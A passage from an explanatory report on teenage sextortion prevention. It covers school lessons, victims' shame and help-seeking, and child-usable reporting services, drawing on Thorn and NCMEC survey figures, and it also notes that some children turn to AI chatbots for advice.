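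A quiz after a school lesson on extortion can show that pupils remember what to do, but a frightened pupil may not do it six months later. To measure the lesson's effect on victimization, researchers would have to give it in some randomly chosen schools and later ask pupils in both those schools and the others whether anyone had threatened them. They should also ask what the victims did, since a programme could leave the number of threats unchanged and still prevent many payments.

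Schools can reach potential offenders, unlike a campaign about overseas criminals. In Thorn's survey, 38% of victims thought the offender was under 18, rising to 54% among those who knew the offender in person. Adults also commit this offence against people they know. In Henry's ten-country survey, 4.8% of adults admitted to the offence. Henry, Ray and Stevens call for prevention education as well as new laws and better policing. A lesson that persuaded a pupil not to threaten an ex-girlfriend would prevent the offence, but it would not stop a stranger in another country who wants money.

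### Shame and asking for help

Advice to tell someone fails if the victim is too ashamed to follow it. In Thorn's survey of sextortion victims, 47% had sought help offline, for instance from a parent, a friend, a school or the police. Victims who knew the offender only online are more likely to face a demand for money, but 40% of them had sought offline help, compared with 58% of those who knew the offender in person.

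A more recent survey, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), covered 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. About one in five of those who had experienced a sexual interaction online told nobody. Fear of shame and judgement had become a more common reason for staying silent. Since 2020, children aged 9 to 12 had become less likely to seek help in person, while teenagers had become more likely to. These results cover all sexual interactions online, including requests for nudes and consensual messages, so they are only a rough guide to how extortion victims behave.

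Young people have some reason to expect blame. Thorn reports in one place that 22% of those surveyed blamed people whose nudes were leaked, and in another that one in three did.

NCMEC's figures show that many children do ask for help. Among reports from the public where the reporter's relationship to the victim was known, 94% came from the child or a parent, and most came from the child. But these reports are weak evidence of how many victims stay silent. In Thorn's survey of sextortion victims, only 14% had gone to the police and 24% had reported the offender to the platform.

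The 94% figure does show that a child has to be able to use a reporting service without an adult's help. A form that asks for a parent's consent, or that a 13-year-old cannot understand, would turn away many of the service's users. eSafety says some victims worry that asking for help will make things worse, so the service should explain what will happen next and whether anyone will contact their parents.

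In Thorn's late 2025 survey, 15% of children who had experienced a sexual interaction online asked an AI tool for advice. A chatbot may be easier to tell than a parent because the child doesn't have to face anyone's disappointment, and it could give the standard advice immediately, at any hour. But poor advice might lead a child to pay, and even a child who gets good advice might still face the threat alone. A useful answer would therefore include how to reach a person.

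A child whose parents have only ever said "never send nudes" has a reason to hide an extortion threat. Parents can remove some of that reason by telling the child beforehand that he can always come to them, whatever he has sent and even if the picture is fake. Thorn recommends this approach, though its survey did not test whether it works.

Early help could prevent suicides among victims of extortion even in years when the number of victims keeps rising. A survey would still count a teenager who tells a parent within an hour as a victim, but he may be less likely to pay, send more pictures or hurt himself. In Thorn's survey of sextortion, 15% of victims had hurt themselves. At least 36 teenagers have died by suicide since 2021 after threats to release their sexual images, according to an NCMEC figure that FinCEN cites.
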